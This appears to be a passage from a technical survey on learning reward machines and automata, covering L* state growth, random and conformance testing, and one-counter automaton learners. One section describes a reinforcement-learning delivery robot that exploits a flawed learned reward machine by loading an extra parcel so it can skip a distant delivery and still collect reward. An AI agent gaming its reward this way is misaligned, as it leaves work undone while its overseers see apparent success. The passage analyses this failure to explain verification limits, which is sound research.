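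These error rates are for networks, not extracted DFAs, but the best version shows how the number of discrete states can stay small. It mostly used two reference vectors, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and kept the nesting depth in its cell state.

On palindromes, which require remembering a whole word, even this version misclassified 10.5% of strings up to length 100 and 29.8% of those up to length 500.

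### Growth when the intended task is regular

A state count can also rise because the teacher makes mistakes about a simple task. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. The network made no mistakes on 20,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. L* proposed the correct seven-state DFA after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepts aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The DFA had 118 states when the time ran out.

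A GRU trained on a simple list format without nesting yielded an even larger DFA. Each state in these automata reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings, but most of these differences are unrelated to the intended task.

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, by Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), repeats such extractions on 3,600 networks of four designs, with ten random seeds for each setting. One task was to accept strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's.

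| Regular task | States in the smallest DFA | States in the DFA from L* |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 to 5 in order | 7 | 118 |
| Lists without nesting | 6 | 441 |
| Even numbers of a's and b's | 4 | over 200 in the largest cases |

Dave and colleagues also trained networks on sequences with two, three, six and eight types of bracket, which no DFA can recognize at every nesting depth. L* returned DFAs with up to about 100 states, fewer than in the worst cases for the regular four-state task. The size of a single learned machine is therefore a poor guide to whether the task is regular.

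With several types of bracket, 100 states cover only shallow nesting. A DFA needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, plus one for failure. With two types, that makes 64 states for depth 5 and 128 for depth 6. With eight types, depth 2 takes 74 states and depth 3 takes 586. The tests included strings of length 50, which can be nested 25 deep.

The researchers compared L* with an older method that groups similar hidden states and treats each group as a state of the DFA. The older method produced DFAs with fewer than 50 states on the bracket tasks and fewer than ten on most runs of the four-state task. On the bracket tasks, its DFAs were also usually more accurate than those from L*. But the user chooses the number of groups, which limits the number of states, so the small size of the DFAs on the bracket tasks is partly a result of that choice.

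### A small non-regular part in a regular device

A real task may be mostly regular, with a count that affects only a few strings. L\* might then ignore the count as noise. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023). They generated 160 random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and added a counter to each. Each letter changes the counter by a fixed whole number from −1 to 6. The combined device accepts a string if the DFA accepts it or the counter ends at zero or below.

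They used a variant of L* that adds one state per round and replaced the equivalence query with a large number of random strings, 99 letters long on average. Since L* might never finish on a non-regular device, they stopped it after 250 rounds. They then measured how often the learned DFA disagreed with the original DFA and with the device.

| Kind of disturbance | Device differs from the original DFA | Learned DFA differs from the original DFA |
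|---|---|---|
| Counter, smallest effect | 0.025% | 0.035% |
| Counter, largest effect | 1.24% | 2.59% |
| Random wrong answers, 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Random wrong answers, 1% | 1% | 12.6% |

When a small proportion of answers was wrong at random, L* removed most of the errors. When a counter caused the errors, the learned DFA differed from the original DFA more than the noisy device did, however small the counter's effect. The learned DFA was also closer to the noisy device than to the original, so L* was partly learning the counter. Ye and colleagues conjecture that L* will try to learn structured noise regardless of how much there is.

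The experiment makes the counter fairly easy to approximate. Under the experiment's letter probabilities, each letter raises the counter by 2 on average, so a long string rarely ends at zero or below. The counter therefore matters mainly on short strings, and a finite machine can handle many of those. But in the counting task, the count matters at every length.

None of these experiments involved a reinforcement-learning agent, so they are only indirect evidence about reward machines. A network answers any membership query immediately, whereas an agent has to produce the string in its environment. A direct test would give the counting task to a learner such as JIRP, raise the maximum episode length step by step, and compare the number of states it learns at each cap with the count derived earlier.

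### What a growth curve can prove

The task is probably regular if the number of states levels off as the horizon grows, and probably non-regular if the number keeps rising, but neither pattern is proof. The counting task and its version capped at N = 1,000 give the same rewards on all strings of up to 2,002 labels, so their curves are identical up to that horizon.

| Horizon | Fewest DFA states, N unlimited | Fewest DFA states, N capped at 1,000 |
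|---|---|---|
| 101 | 103 | 103 |
| 1,001 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| 2,001 | 2,003 | 2,003 |
| 2,003 | 2,005 | 2,003 |
| 4,001 | 4,003 | 2,003 |

No learner can tell from finite data whether a task is regular, because every finite sample fits both a regular and a non-regular task. If only the rewarded strings in the sample earn a reward, the task is regular, since any finite set of strings is regular. Also rewarding every a^N b c^N longer than all the strings in the sample makes the task non-regular without changing the sample.

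Even a perfect teacher can show that a task is regular, by confirming a hypothesis, but its answers can't show that a task is non-regular. Each rejection gives the learner one more counterexample, and any finite number of counterexamples and query answers still fits some regular task.

The bracket networks show how long growth can continue in a regular language. The GRU's hidden state is 100 numbers. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, the network has at most 2^3,200 hidden states, so in principle it is a finite automaton. With a perfect equivalence test, L* would eventually stop, but the run would take too long to finish and the resulting automaton would be too large to store.

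Karp's theorem doesn't provide a finite test either. A non-regular task can fall below the bound at any particular horizon, as the variant that rewards only powers of ten does at horizon 200. The capped task is regular, yet it meets the bound at every horizon from 3 to 4,003.

The proof of the theorem does, however, show that whenever the minimum number of states increases at a horizon n, it increases to at least (n + 3)/2. Suppose the minimum has stayed at 13 up to horizon 101. Any further increase would come at horizon 102 or later and bring it to at least 53. So either some 13-state DFA is correct for strings of every length, or the task needs at least 53 states and possibly infinitely many. Drawing this conclusion requires knowing the correct answer for every string up to horizon 101.

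### If a grammar or stack machine is available

When the user already has an exact description of the task, the question may have a definite answer. One such description is a context-free grammar, a finite set of rules for replacing symbols. The counting task has a grammar with two rules, which let S become aSc or b. Another description is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It is deterministic if it never has a choice between moves.

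Regularity is undecidable for context-free grammars, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every grammar whether its language is regular. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide whether a given context-free grammar G generates every string over its alphabet. Let G use the letters a, b and c, and consider all strings x#y in which x is a rewarded sequence of the counting task or G generates y. A program can easily construct a context-free grammar for this language.

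If G generates every string, the new language contains every x#y and is regular. If G does not generate some string w, then x#w belongs to the new language exactly when x has the form a^N b c^N. We could then turn a DFA for the new language into one for the counting task by making a state accepting whenever reading #w from it leads to acceptance. No DFA exists for the counting task, so the new language isn't regular. An algorithm that decided regularity would therefore also decide whether G generates every string, which is impossible.

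Stearns proved in 1967 that it is decidable whether a deterministic pushdown automaton accepts a regular language. If it does, the smallest DFA for that language has a computable size limit. An algorithm can therefore compare the automaton with every DFA up to that size, and if none matches, the language isn't regular. Valiant lowered the limit in 1975, but it is still doubly exponential in the size of the pushdown automaton, so checking every DFA is practical only for tiny automata.

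A simple deterministic stack machine describes the counting task by adding a symbol for each a and removing one for each c. A designer who can write this machine can establish, before training an agent, that no finite reward machine is sufficient. In most applications of reward-machine learning, though, the designer has no such description.

### Signals to look for in practice

Without an exact description, a user can still collect evidence, most directly by running the learner at several maximum episode lengths. Growth during a single run is not informative, because a learner also adds states on regular tasks until it finds the right machine. With caps of 25, 51 and 101 labels, a learner on the counting task should settle at 26, 52 and 102 states, whereas on a regular task with a 13-state machine it should stay at 13. Repeating each run with different random seeds helps identify unusually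 large machines like those Dave and colleagues found.

A plateau in the state count is meaningful only if the learner has seen longer successes. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the extraction method described above to 15 non-regular languages. For some of them, extraction stopped too early because neither the hypothesis nor the rough automaton accounted for long strings, so the two agreed while both were wrong about the network. The researchers had to force further splits or sample strings from the network to restart L*.

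The user can also test the finished machine on traces longer than those it was trained on. For example, a machine learned with a cap of 11 labels should be tested on a^6 b c^6, which has 13. If each of the three labels is equally likely at every step, a random string of 13 labels has only about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being this one, so it is better to take a successful trace and lengthen the parts that repeat.

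The third signal is that the new states repeat a pattern. In the L* run on the counting task, each counterexample from aabcc onwards added two states, one for a further a and one for a further c still due. Yellin and Weiss looked for such repetition in automata that L* extracted from small LSTMs. For the language a^n b^n, L* produced 18 successive DFAs, and the same pattern of states was added 16 times. For a similar language with two choices for each letter, the pattern was added 14 times in 16 DFAs.

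The sequences also contained errors, especially in the first few automata, but wrong patterns rarely appeared more than once. Yellin and Weiss therefore ignored any pattern that occurred only once and recovered a correct grammar for 10 of the 15 languages. Repetition thus helps separate growth caused by counting or nesting from growth caused by a teacher's scattered mistakes.

A repeating pattern in the added states can't distinguish the counting task from its capped version, because the learner adds the same pair of states for every N up to 1,000 in both. But the pattern does predict which states the learner will add next and which longer trace will show that they are needed. If the learner has just added states for a sixth a, the user can test a^7 b c^7 immediately instead of waiting for the agent to produce it.

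## Why a learned machine can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose the counting task describes a delivery robot. The robot loads N parcels at a depot, drives off and delivers them. The label a stands for a parcel loaded, b for the departure and c for a parcel delivered. A learner has inferred a reward machine for this task, and a safety engineer wants to know whether a robot that collects the machine's reward has really delivered everything. The case for trusting the machine goes like this:

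1. The machine gives the recorded rewards on every trace in the data.
2. It passed an equivalence test.
3. So it gives the correct reward on every label sequence the robot can produce.
4. A model checker, which is a program that searches all reachable states of a finite model, proved on the product of machine and environment that the machine gives the reward only when no deliveries are due.
5. So a robot that collects the reward has delivered every parcel.

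For a regular task, all five statements can be true. If the robot can load any number of parcels, statement 3 is false for every finite machine, and the engineer can know this before seeing any data. Statements 1, 2 and 4 can still be true. Statement 3 would follow from statement 2 if the test were a true equivalence query, because only a correct machine passes one. In practice, testers use random sampling or conformance testing instead, which give weaker guarantees.

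### Testing on random traces

Angluin replaces the equivalence query with strings drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a string drawn in this way. The user chooses a tolerable error e and a confidence 1 − d. At the i-th query, counting from 0, the tester draws

(1/e) × (ln(1/d) + (i + 1) ln 2)

strings, rounded up. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of them, that string is the counterexample. Otherwise the learner stops and returns the hypothesis.

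*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives the rule by dividing the permitted risk d among the queries. A hypothesis with an error above e gets each string right with probability less than 1 − e, so it passes q draws with probability less than (1 − e)^q, which is at most exp(−eq). With the number of draws above, this comes to d/2^(i+1). Over any number of queries, these risks add up to at most d, so with probability at least 1 − d, the learner never accepts a hypothesis whose error exceeds e. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts this with exact identification, where the returned machine must be right on every string.

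The derivation doesn't assume that the task is regular. Ye and colleagues point out that the procedure works with any language for which someone can answer membership queries. However, the procedure can stop too early if the hypothesis is wrong but every sampled string happens to agree with it.

The guarantee depends heavily on the distribution of test strings. Ye and colleagues build each random string one label at a time, with a fixed probability of stopping at each step. Such strings almost never complete the counting task. With three equally likely labels and their average length of 99, a machine that never gives a reward is wrong on only 0.37% of strings, so it would meet a tolerance of 1%. A better distribution would include many successes and near misses.

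### A test with 1,201 traces

Suppose the tester draws N with probability 2^−(N+1), so that N is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and so on. Half the test strings are a^N b c^N, which the machine should accept. The other half are a^N b c^(N+1), which it should reject because they contain one c too many. The hypothesis is the DFA version of the cut-off machine for N up to 12, which rejects every string with a larger N.

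This machine is wrong only when N is 13 or more and the string is correct. N is 13 or more with probability 2^−13, and the string is correct with probability ½, so the error rate is 2^−14, or about 0.006%.

With e = 0.01, d = 0.05 and i = 12, the formula gives 100 × (2.996 + 9.011) = 1,200.7, so the tester draws 1,201 strings. The machine passes with probability (1 − 2^−14)^1201, which is about 0.93. If the test compared the rewards at every step instead of the final answer, the strings with an extra c would also expose the error, because they contain a completed delivery, but the machine would still pass with probability of about 0.86.

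| Largest N the machine handles | Error | Probability of passing 1,201 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78% | less than 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.098% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 75% |
| 12 | 0.0061% | 93% |
| 16 | 0.00038% | 99.5% |

Each additional count halves the error, but each additional query adds only about 69 strings to the test. The test therefore becomes less likely to find a mistake as the learner adds counts, and eventually the learner stops.

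The guarantee holds in this example, since the machine's error is about 160 times smaller than the tester allowed. But that error applies only to strings drawn from the test distribution. If a customer always orders 13 parcels, the machine is wrong about every completed delivery.

The guarantee can carry over from the test distribution to a similar one. If no string is more than r times as likely in use as in the test, the error in use is at most r times the error in the test. For a robot that always delivers 13 parcels, r is 32,768, because the string a^13 b c^13 has probability 2^−15 in the test. With a tolerance of 1%, the bound is about 328, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

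A stricter tolerance postpones the problem and requires many more strings. To exclude a machine that stops at 12, e must be below 2^−14, which requires about 197,000 strings at the same query. The machine that stops at 13 would then meet the tolerance, since its error is 2^−15.

In reinforcement learning, counterexamples usually come from the agent's own episodes, so its current policy determines the test distribution. The hypothesis helps shape that policy. If the robot can choose its load, the cut-off machine gives it no reason to load a thirteenth parcel, so its episodes rarely reveal that the machine is wrong about 13 parcels.

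### Conformance testing

A conformance tester uses the structure of the hypothesis to choose the test strings. The best-known procedure is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed for finite-state machines. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, build the test suite from three ingredients:

- A state cover P contains a string that leads to each state of the hypothesis.
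- The infixes are all strings of at most k + 1 labels, for a number k that the tester chooses.
- A characterisation set W contains enough strings to distinguish any two states of the hypothesis by their outputs.

Every test consists of a string from P, then an infix, then a string from W. If the true machine has at most k more states than the hypothesis and the two give the same outputs on every test, they are equivalent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) states the case k = 0, where the true machine has no more states than the hypothesis, and stresses that the conclusion is strong because a finite suite establishes agreement on infinitely many inputs.

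The reward-machine versions of the cut-off and looping machines for N up to 12 have 26 states each. (The looping machine is the equally small one that stays in its state for twelve a's when it reads another.) The state cover needs 26 strings. Two strings are enough for W, namely c^12 and b c^12, because the position of the reward reveals how many deliveries the machine considers due. The number of tests, counting any duplicates, is then as follows:

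| k | Tests | Looping machine | Cut-off machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 208 | fails | passes |
| 1 | 676 | fails | passes |
| 2 | 2,080 | fails | fails |
| 10 | 13.8 million | fails | fails |

The looping machine fails even with k = 0. The string a^12 takes the machine to its state for twelve a's, the infix adds another a, and b c^12 completes the test a^13 b c^12. The machine gives a reward at the last step, but the task doesn't.

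To expose the cut-off machine, a test has to contain a^13 b c^13. The tester can form this string from a^12, the infix abc and c^12, which requires k = 2. The theorem also implies that a suite for k = 2 must distinguish the hypothesis from the machine for N up to 13, since that machine has 28 states, two more than the hypothesis.

Conformance testing is therefore much better than random sampling at finding the errors in this example. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) cites experiments in which W-method suites were considerably stronger than random tests, even when the true machine had more states than the guarantee covers.

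The advantage depends on being able to produce the tests. In a simulator, the tester can set N to 13. If the environment instead draws N with probability 2^−(N+1), only one episode in 16,384 has N = 13, and the agent must wait for it.

Conformance testing can't show that a machine is correct here. With k = 1, the cut-off machine passes every test, and the theorem correctly implies that it equals the true machine if the true machine has at most 27 states. No finite machine is correct for this task, so that condition is false, and it is still false with the higher state limit for k = 1,000. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that for any finite test suite, someone can construct a machine that passes all the tests and still differs from the hypothesis.

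The choice of k also determines whether the learner stops. With k = 1, even the cut-off machine for N up to 1 passes, so a learner can return a four-state machine that handles only a single parcel. With k = 2, the cut-off machine fails for every N from 1 upwards, so a learner that proposes these machines one after another, as L* did with its perfect teacher, never stops. The user has to interrupt it and is left with a hypothesis that hasn't passed its test.

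### Wider guarantees and smaller suites

Recent work has tried to make the assumption about extra states more realistic. *New Fault Domains* limits their distance instead of their number, assuming that a tester can reach every state of the true machine by adding at most k labels to one of the known strings. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k. Two refinements of the W-method, the Wp-method and the HSI-method, provide the stronger guarantee.

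For the hypothesis with 26 states and k = 10, the older guarantee covers the counting task with caps up to 17, where the machine has 36 states. The newer guarantee covers caps up to 21, because a^21 b is ten labels away from a^12. The uncapped task has states at every distance from a^12, so it doesn't satisfy the newer assumption for any k either.

The number of tests grows roughly like the k-th power of the number of labels. Kruger and colleagues (2024) reduce it by leaving out labels that seem irrelevant. In a toy coffee machine with four inputs, two appear to do nothing, and dropping these from the infixes reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. Kruger and colleagues warn that a restricted suite can miss counterexamples and that a tester who can't look inside the system can't check whether the restriction is justified. They therefore combine several restricted suites and favour those that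 have found counterexamples before.

The cut-off machine shows why such a restriction is dangerous. It sends a thirteenth a to the failed state, so a tester who dropped at each state the labels that seem to lead only to failure would drop a after a^12 and lose the test that exposes the machine's error.

Kruger and colleagues (2026) study systems in which an error is permanent and visible, such as a network connection that closes. They prove that tests of these systems can stop at the first error without weakening the guarantee, as long as the true machine also has permanent errors. In the counting task, the agent receives 0 for both an unfinished delivery and a spoiled one, so it can't tell them apart from the reward. If the environment marked spoiled sequences, thirteen a's alone would refute the cut-off machine, which predicts a mark that would not appear. The looping machine predicts no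 mark at that point, so refuting it would still require the full test.

### A valid proof with a false conclusion

Suppose the tester used random sampling and the learner returned the looping machine. This machine gives the same answers on the test strings above as the cut-off machine, so it also passes with probability 0.93. The string a^13 b c^12 never appears in that test. The engineer now wants to prove that the robot gets the reward only if it has delivered every parcel.

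In the 108-cell grid, the product of environment and machine has at most 2,808 pairs, which a model checker can search very quickly. Stating the property is harder because the environment's state records where the robot is but not how many parcels it has loaded. "As many c's as a's" is a non-regular condition, and standard finite-state model checkers can't express it for unlimited N.

The engineer can instead use the machine's states, which seem to contain the count. Each number of parcels loaded before departure, from 0 to 12, has its own state, as does each number still due afterwards, from 1 to 12. The property to check is then that no deliveries are due after any step on which the machine gives the reward. Only two transitions give the reward, a departure with nothing loaded and a delivery when exactly one was due. The property holds for both, so the model checker reports a proof.

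The proof is valid, but the state for twelve parcels stands for twelve or more. If the robot loads thirteen, the machine stays in that state. After the robot departs, the machine gives the reward on the twelfth delivery, with one parcel still on board.

The same proof succeeds for the cut-off machine, where the conclusion happens to be true. That machine gives the reward only for complete deliveries, but it incorrectly gives none for larger ones, so it does not satisfy a different property, that a robot which delivers everything always gets the reward. The engineer can tell which of the two machines the learner has returned by checking its transition on a thirteenth a.

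A model checker can find the error in the looping machine if the environment model keeps its own count of the parcels on board. If this count goes up to 13, the product has at most 39,312 states and the search finds the violation a^13 b c^12, but it finds no violation if the count stops at 12. The engineer has to choose this limit, much as the tester has to choose k.

Random testing and a proof together can support a weaker claim. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) verifies programs using a learned model and applies the sampling guarantee to the result. It counts a property as valid if, with the stated confidence, the probability of a violation is at most the tolerated error. For the delivery robot, the claim would be that at most 1% of strings from the test distribution receive a reward with a parcel undelivered. This is true, but it does not apply to a day when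 every order has 13 parcels, because that day's orders do not follow the test distribution.

### What a policy does with the error

An agent can benefit from the error without looking for it. When trained on the product, it chooses its actions from its position and the machine's state, and after the departure the machine is in the same state for 13 parcels as for 12. The agent therefore makes 12 deliveries, collects the reward and stops. With 20 parcels, it leaves eight undelivered.

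If the agent can choose its load, it may also have a reason to cause the error. Suppose the depot lets the robot leave once it has loaded at least 12 parcels. Eleven of the first 12 go to nearby addresses and take five steps each to deliver, while the last goes to a distant address and takes 60. Loading an extra parcel for a nearby address takes three steps. The discount factor is 0.99, and the looping machine supplies the reward.

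| Plan | Steps until the machine gives the reward | Discounted reward from the machine | Reward under the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 12, deliver all 12 | 115 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Load 13, deliver the 12 nearby parcels | 63 | 0.53 | 0 |

Q-learning on the product would eventually learn the second plan, in which the robot loads an unneeded parcel so that it can leave the distant one in the van. Random exploration can discover this, because the machine still requires only twelve deliveries after the robot loads a thirteenth parcel. The step counts are invented, but the same incentive exists whenever a delivery takes more steps than loading and delivering a substitute.

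The cut-off machine causes the opposite problem. After a thirteenth parcel, no sequence of actions leads to a reward, so all actions have the same value. If the environment has loaded 13 parcels onto the robot, the machine's rewards do not train the policy to deliver any of them.

The learner can correct both failures as long as the agent still receives the true rewards, because the first trip on which the machine is wrong provides a counterexample. The error persists if the machine has replaced the original source of rewards, for example because the agent trains in a simulator or nobody confirms the deliveries any more. Replacing a costly source of rewards may be the reason for learning the machine, in which case the learner can no longer correct it once training switches to the machine's rewards.

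### When deployment stays within the training horizon

The engineer can object that real robots don't carry unlimited loads. If the van holds 12 parcels, a thirteenth *a* can't happen, and both machines are right about every trip that starts with loading and ends with deliveries. Statement 3 is then true, and the rest of the argument follows. This objection is sound for many practical tasks, since almost every physical system has some limit. A finite machine is exact as long as it is used within the horizon up to which it is correct. To rely on this, the engineer has to enforce a limit on episodes, cover every case up to that limit, and state the limit when claiming the machine is correct.

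The machines above are correct up to 25 labels, and the looping machine fails at 26, so the limit has to be exact. A limit in the training software has no effect if the deployed robot runs without that software. A limit enforced in deployment can still fail if the software doesn't reset the machine between trips. If a robot abandons one trip after loading five parcels and loads ten more on the next, the machine reads a sequence with 15 a's, although neither trip was long. A physical limit, such as the size of the van, is more dependable, but it stops being reliable if the same machine is used with a larger van.

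The agent must also plan within the limit. If it plans on the ordinary product, it counts rewards that lie beyond the limit. With the looping machine, it might load 13 parcels and head for a reward at the 26th label, although its episode ends at the 25th.

The difficulty of complete coverage depends on the environment. If it produces only a's, then one b, then c's, 26 sequences of 25 labels contain all the shorter ones as prefixes, and a tester can check them in an afternoon. If the labels can come in any order, there are about 847 billion sequences of 25 labels. An episode limit also gives conformance testers a bound on the number of states, but for an unknown task that bound is the size of the tree described earlier, about 424 billion states, so the resulting k is too large to use.

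The agent is certain to produce every attainable sequence only if it never stops exploring, so training for a fixed time may miss some. If each value of N has probability 2^−(N+1), there is a 30% chance that 10,000 episodes include none with N = 12. A machine that handles only N up to 11 would then fit all the data, and the stated limit of 25 labels would be wrong.

The full claim would be that in trips of at most 25 labels, a robot that collects the reward has delivered every parcel. A model checker's report leaves out the 25-label limit because the search covers runs of every length through the product. Someone who receives the machine and the proof without the training records can't know about this limit.

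The engineer can build the limit into the model by adding a counter for the labels read. The product then grows to at most 73,008 states, and the proof covers only trips within the limit. If the model also has an independent count of the parcels, the model checker can test the real condition instead of the names of the machine's states. The robot needs the same label counter in operation and a rule for what to do when the counter reaches 25. Ending the episode there could leave the robot on the road with undelivered parcels.

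## Learning a machine with a counter or a stack instead

Every finite machine for the counting task fails at some N because it stores the count in its states. A machine with a separate counter needs only three states to give the correct reward for every N. Automata theorists have designed several algorithms that learn such machines. These algorithms differ mainly in what the teacher must provide, which also determines whether a reinforcement-learning agent could use them.

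### A one-counter automaton for the counting task

A deterministic one-counter automaton is a finite automaton with a counter that starts at 0 and never falls below 0. Its next move depends on its state, the label it reads and whether the counter is zero or positive. With Q for the set of control states and Σ for the set of labels, two functions describe the moves:

- δ₀: Q × Σ → Q × {0, +1}, when the counter is zero
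- δ₁: Q × Σ → Q × {−1, 0, +1}, when the counter is positive

Each move gives the next state and the change in the counter. The automaton can't directly tell a count of 5 from a count of 6, but it can count down and notice when it reaches zero. This version is called real-time because it makes exactly one move per label. The following automaton solves the counting task:

| State | Label | If the counter is zero | If the counter is positive |
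|---|---|---|---|
| before b | a | before b, +1 | before b, +1 |
| before b | b | done | after b, −1 |
| after b | c | done | after b, −1 |

All other transitions lead to a state called "failed", and "done" is the only accepting state. On aabcc, the two a's raise the counter to 2, the b lowers it to 1, and the first c lowers it to 0. The second c completes the task because the counter is already at zero. The b lowers the counter because the automaton tests for zero before each transition, so the counter must be one less than the number of c's still to come.

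This automaton has four states, whereas a DFA needs 103 at horizon 101. If the machine outputs rewards on its transitions, "done" and "failed" can be the same state, which leaves three.

Some definitions accept a string only if the counter also ends at zero. The b can then leave the counter unchanged, and "after b" can serve as the accepting state. Under either definition, a DFA is a one-counter automaton that never uses its counter, so a learner for the larger class can still return a finite machine when the task is regular.

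### Labels that fix the count

In a visibly one-counter automaton, each label always has the same effect on the counter. If acceptance requires a zero counter, then for the counting task a raises the counter, c lowers it and b leaves it unchanged. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) describes a learner for these automata that Neider and Löding published in 2010.

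Besides the usual membership and equivalence queries, this learner makes partial equivalence queries. In each one, it submits a DFA and a bound k, and the teacher checks whether the DFA accepts exactly the strings in the language that keep the counter at or below k. The learner builds DFAs for increasing values of k and sorts their states into levels by counter value, leaving out states that cannot reach an accepting state.

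In the counting task, level 3 contains two states, "three a's seen" and "three c's due". From "three a's seen", an a leads to "four a's seen" on level 4, and a b leads to "three c's due". From there, a c leads to "two c's due" on level 2. Every level follows this pattern, except that level 0 has no transition on c.

Neider and Löding proved that the levels of any visibly one-counter language have a limited number of states and eventually repeat with a fixed period. The learner looks for this repetition, turns the repeating block into control states, and submits the resulting one-counter automaton as an equivalence query. In the counting task, the block is a single level with two states, the same two that L\* adds for every further count. The learner can therefore work out how to use the counter from the way the DFA grows.

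The repeating block can be much larger than the automaton behind it. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) gives an example in which each string has n a's, then a symbol for a prime number that divides n, then n − 1 b's and a final a. With the primes 2 and 3, the block has 12 states. With 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, an automaton with 31 states is enough, but the block has 4,620 because the pattern repeats only every 2,310 levels. The learner's worst-case running time is therefore exponential in the size of the smallest automaton.

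### Asking for the counter value

In a general real-time automaton, the same label can raise the counter in one state and lower it in another. In 1995, Fahmy and Roos claimed to have a learner for this case, but Bruyère and colleagues could neither reconstruct the algorithm nor follow its proofs. Their learner adds the counter-value query, in which the teacher returns the counter's value after a given string.

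With these values, the learner can mark each label with its effect on the counter, which turns the target into a visibly one-counter automaton over a larger alphabet. The learner then uses Neider and Löding's method as a subroutine. Its observation table stores each answer with a counter value, or with a wildcard where the value doesn't matter yet. The algorithm needs exponential time and space and up to exponentially many queries. Bruyère and colleagues tested it on random automata and on a program that checks whether documents in JSON, a common data format, have the right structure.

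Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, avoid the search for a repeating block. Their algorithm, MinOCA, marks each label with whether the counter was zero or positive just before it. With the four-state automaton above as the teacher, the first three successes after b look like this:

| Success | With the marks |
|---|---|
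| abc | a₀ b₊ c₀ |
| aabcc | a₀ a₊ b₊ c₊ c₀ |
| aaabccc | a₀ a₊ a₊ b₊ c₊ c₊ c₀ |

The marked strings all consist of a₀, any number of a₊, one b₊, any number of c₊ and a final c₀. This pattern is regular, so a DFA with four states can recognise it at every length. The last c is marked 0 only if the numbers of a's and c's match, so the DFA doesn't have to check that itself.

MinOCA fills an observation table much as L\* does, but also records counter values. It then uses a SAT solver to find the smallest DFA that fits the marked strings. The solver cannot merge two histories if the same label changes the counter differently after each and their counters are both zero or both positive. Finally, MinOCA turns the DFA into a one-counter automaton by adding the recorded counter changes to its transitions.

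For the equivalence query, the teacher checks whether the hypothesis accepts the same strings as the teacher's own automaton and has the same counter value after every string. If not, the teacher returns a shortest string on which the two differ. For automata with K states, requiring equal counter values makes the time for this check grow roughly as K⁵, compared with K²⁶ for the general method.

MinOCA makes at most n⁵ + 1 equivalence queries to learn a target with n states. The hypothesis never has more states than the target, and Mathew and colleagues prove that a shortest counterexample then never raises the counter above n⁴. For each counter value, the target has at most n configurations, so the table has at most n distinct rows. Each counterexample adds a distinct row, so there are at most n × n⁴ counterexamples.

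The number of calls to the solver has the same limit, but each call can take exponential time. A learner that must return a smallest automaton cannot avoid some hard computation, because minimising visibly one-counter automata is NP-complete. Unlike a regular language, a one-counter language may have several smallest automata with different structures.

Mathew and colleagues compared MinOCA with Bruyère and colleagues' learner on random automata with two to five labels. They generated 400 automata of each size and allowed five minutes per automaton.

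| States in the target | Learnt by Bruyère and colleagues' method | Learnt by MinOCA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 370 | 400 |
| 7 | 87 | 400 |
| 10 | 37 | 400 |
| 12 | 29 | 361 |
| 15 | 13 | 31 |

For targets with ten states, MinOCA needed 3.3 equivalence queries on average and returned automata with about eight states. The older method needed 231 queries and returned automata with about 41 states, although these averages cover only the 37 targets it learnt. It also used an approximate equivalence test, so some of its results may be wrong.

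The longest counterexample that MinOCA received averaged only about five labels. Short strings therefore seem to be enough to identify the structure of random automata of this kind, unlike in the example with prime numbers. In a separate test on automata that accept by state alone, MinOCA took 16.6 seconds on average for ten states, and the solver accounted for 16.2 of those seconds.

### Replacing the solver with state merging

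*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a state-merging algorithm called OPNI. OPNI applies RPNI, the method behind JIRP's faster variant, to the marked strings and rejects any merge that would contradict the recorded answers or counter changes. The complete learner, OCA-L\*, makes the same kinds of query as MinOCA.

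OCA-L\* learnt some real-time automata with well over 15 states within five minutes, while MinOCA learnt none of that size. Guha and colleagues tested both algorithms on 40 visibly one-counter automata of each size, with a limit of 20 minutes. OCA-L\* learnt most of those with up to 60 states and close to half of those with 100, while MinOCA learnt none with more than 20.

The merging algorithm does not limit the size of its result, so the argument for n⁵ queries no longer applies. When a hypothesis has more states than the target, its shortest counterexample can be longer and make the counter rise higher. That counterexample may lead to an even larger hypothesis, and Guha and colleagues note that the process may never end. Unlike L\*, which never stops on the counting task because no finite automaton is correct, OCA-L\* can run forever even when a small one-counter automaton is correct.

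### Learning without counter values

OL\*, the polynomial-time algorithm that Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith published in 2025, uses only membership and equivalence queries, as L\* does. The teacher must always return a shortest counterexample. OL\* also covers a slightly larger class of automata, which can reset the counter to zero in one move. On the counting task, it works roughly as follows:

1. It guesses the number n of states in the smallest one-counter automaton, starting from 1. It then runs L\* until it has a DFA that is right up to a certain length, which is polynomial in n.
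2. It picks a DFA state some distance from the start, such as the one for i a's. It looks for a part of the shortest string to that state that it can repeat. Repeating a single a gives the row of states for i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on.
3. It gives the whole row one colour and follows each label from all its states at once. A b leads to the row of states with i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on c's due, which gets another colour. A c leads from every state in the original row to the failed state, which gets a third.
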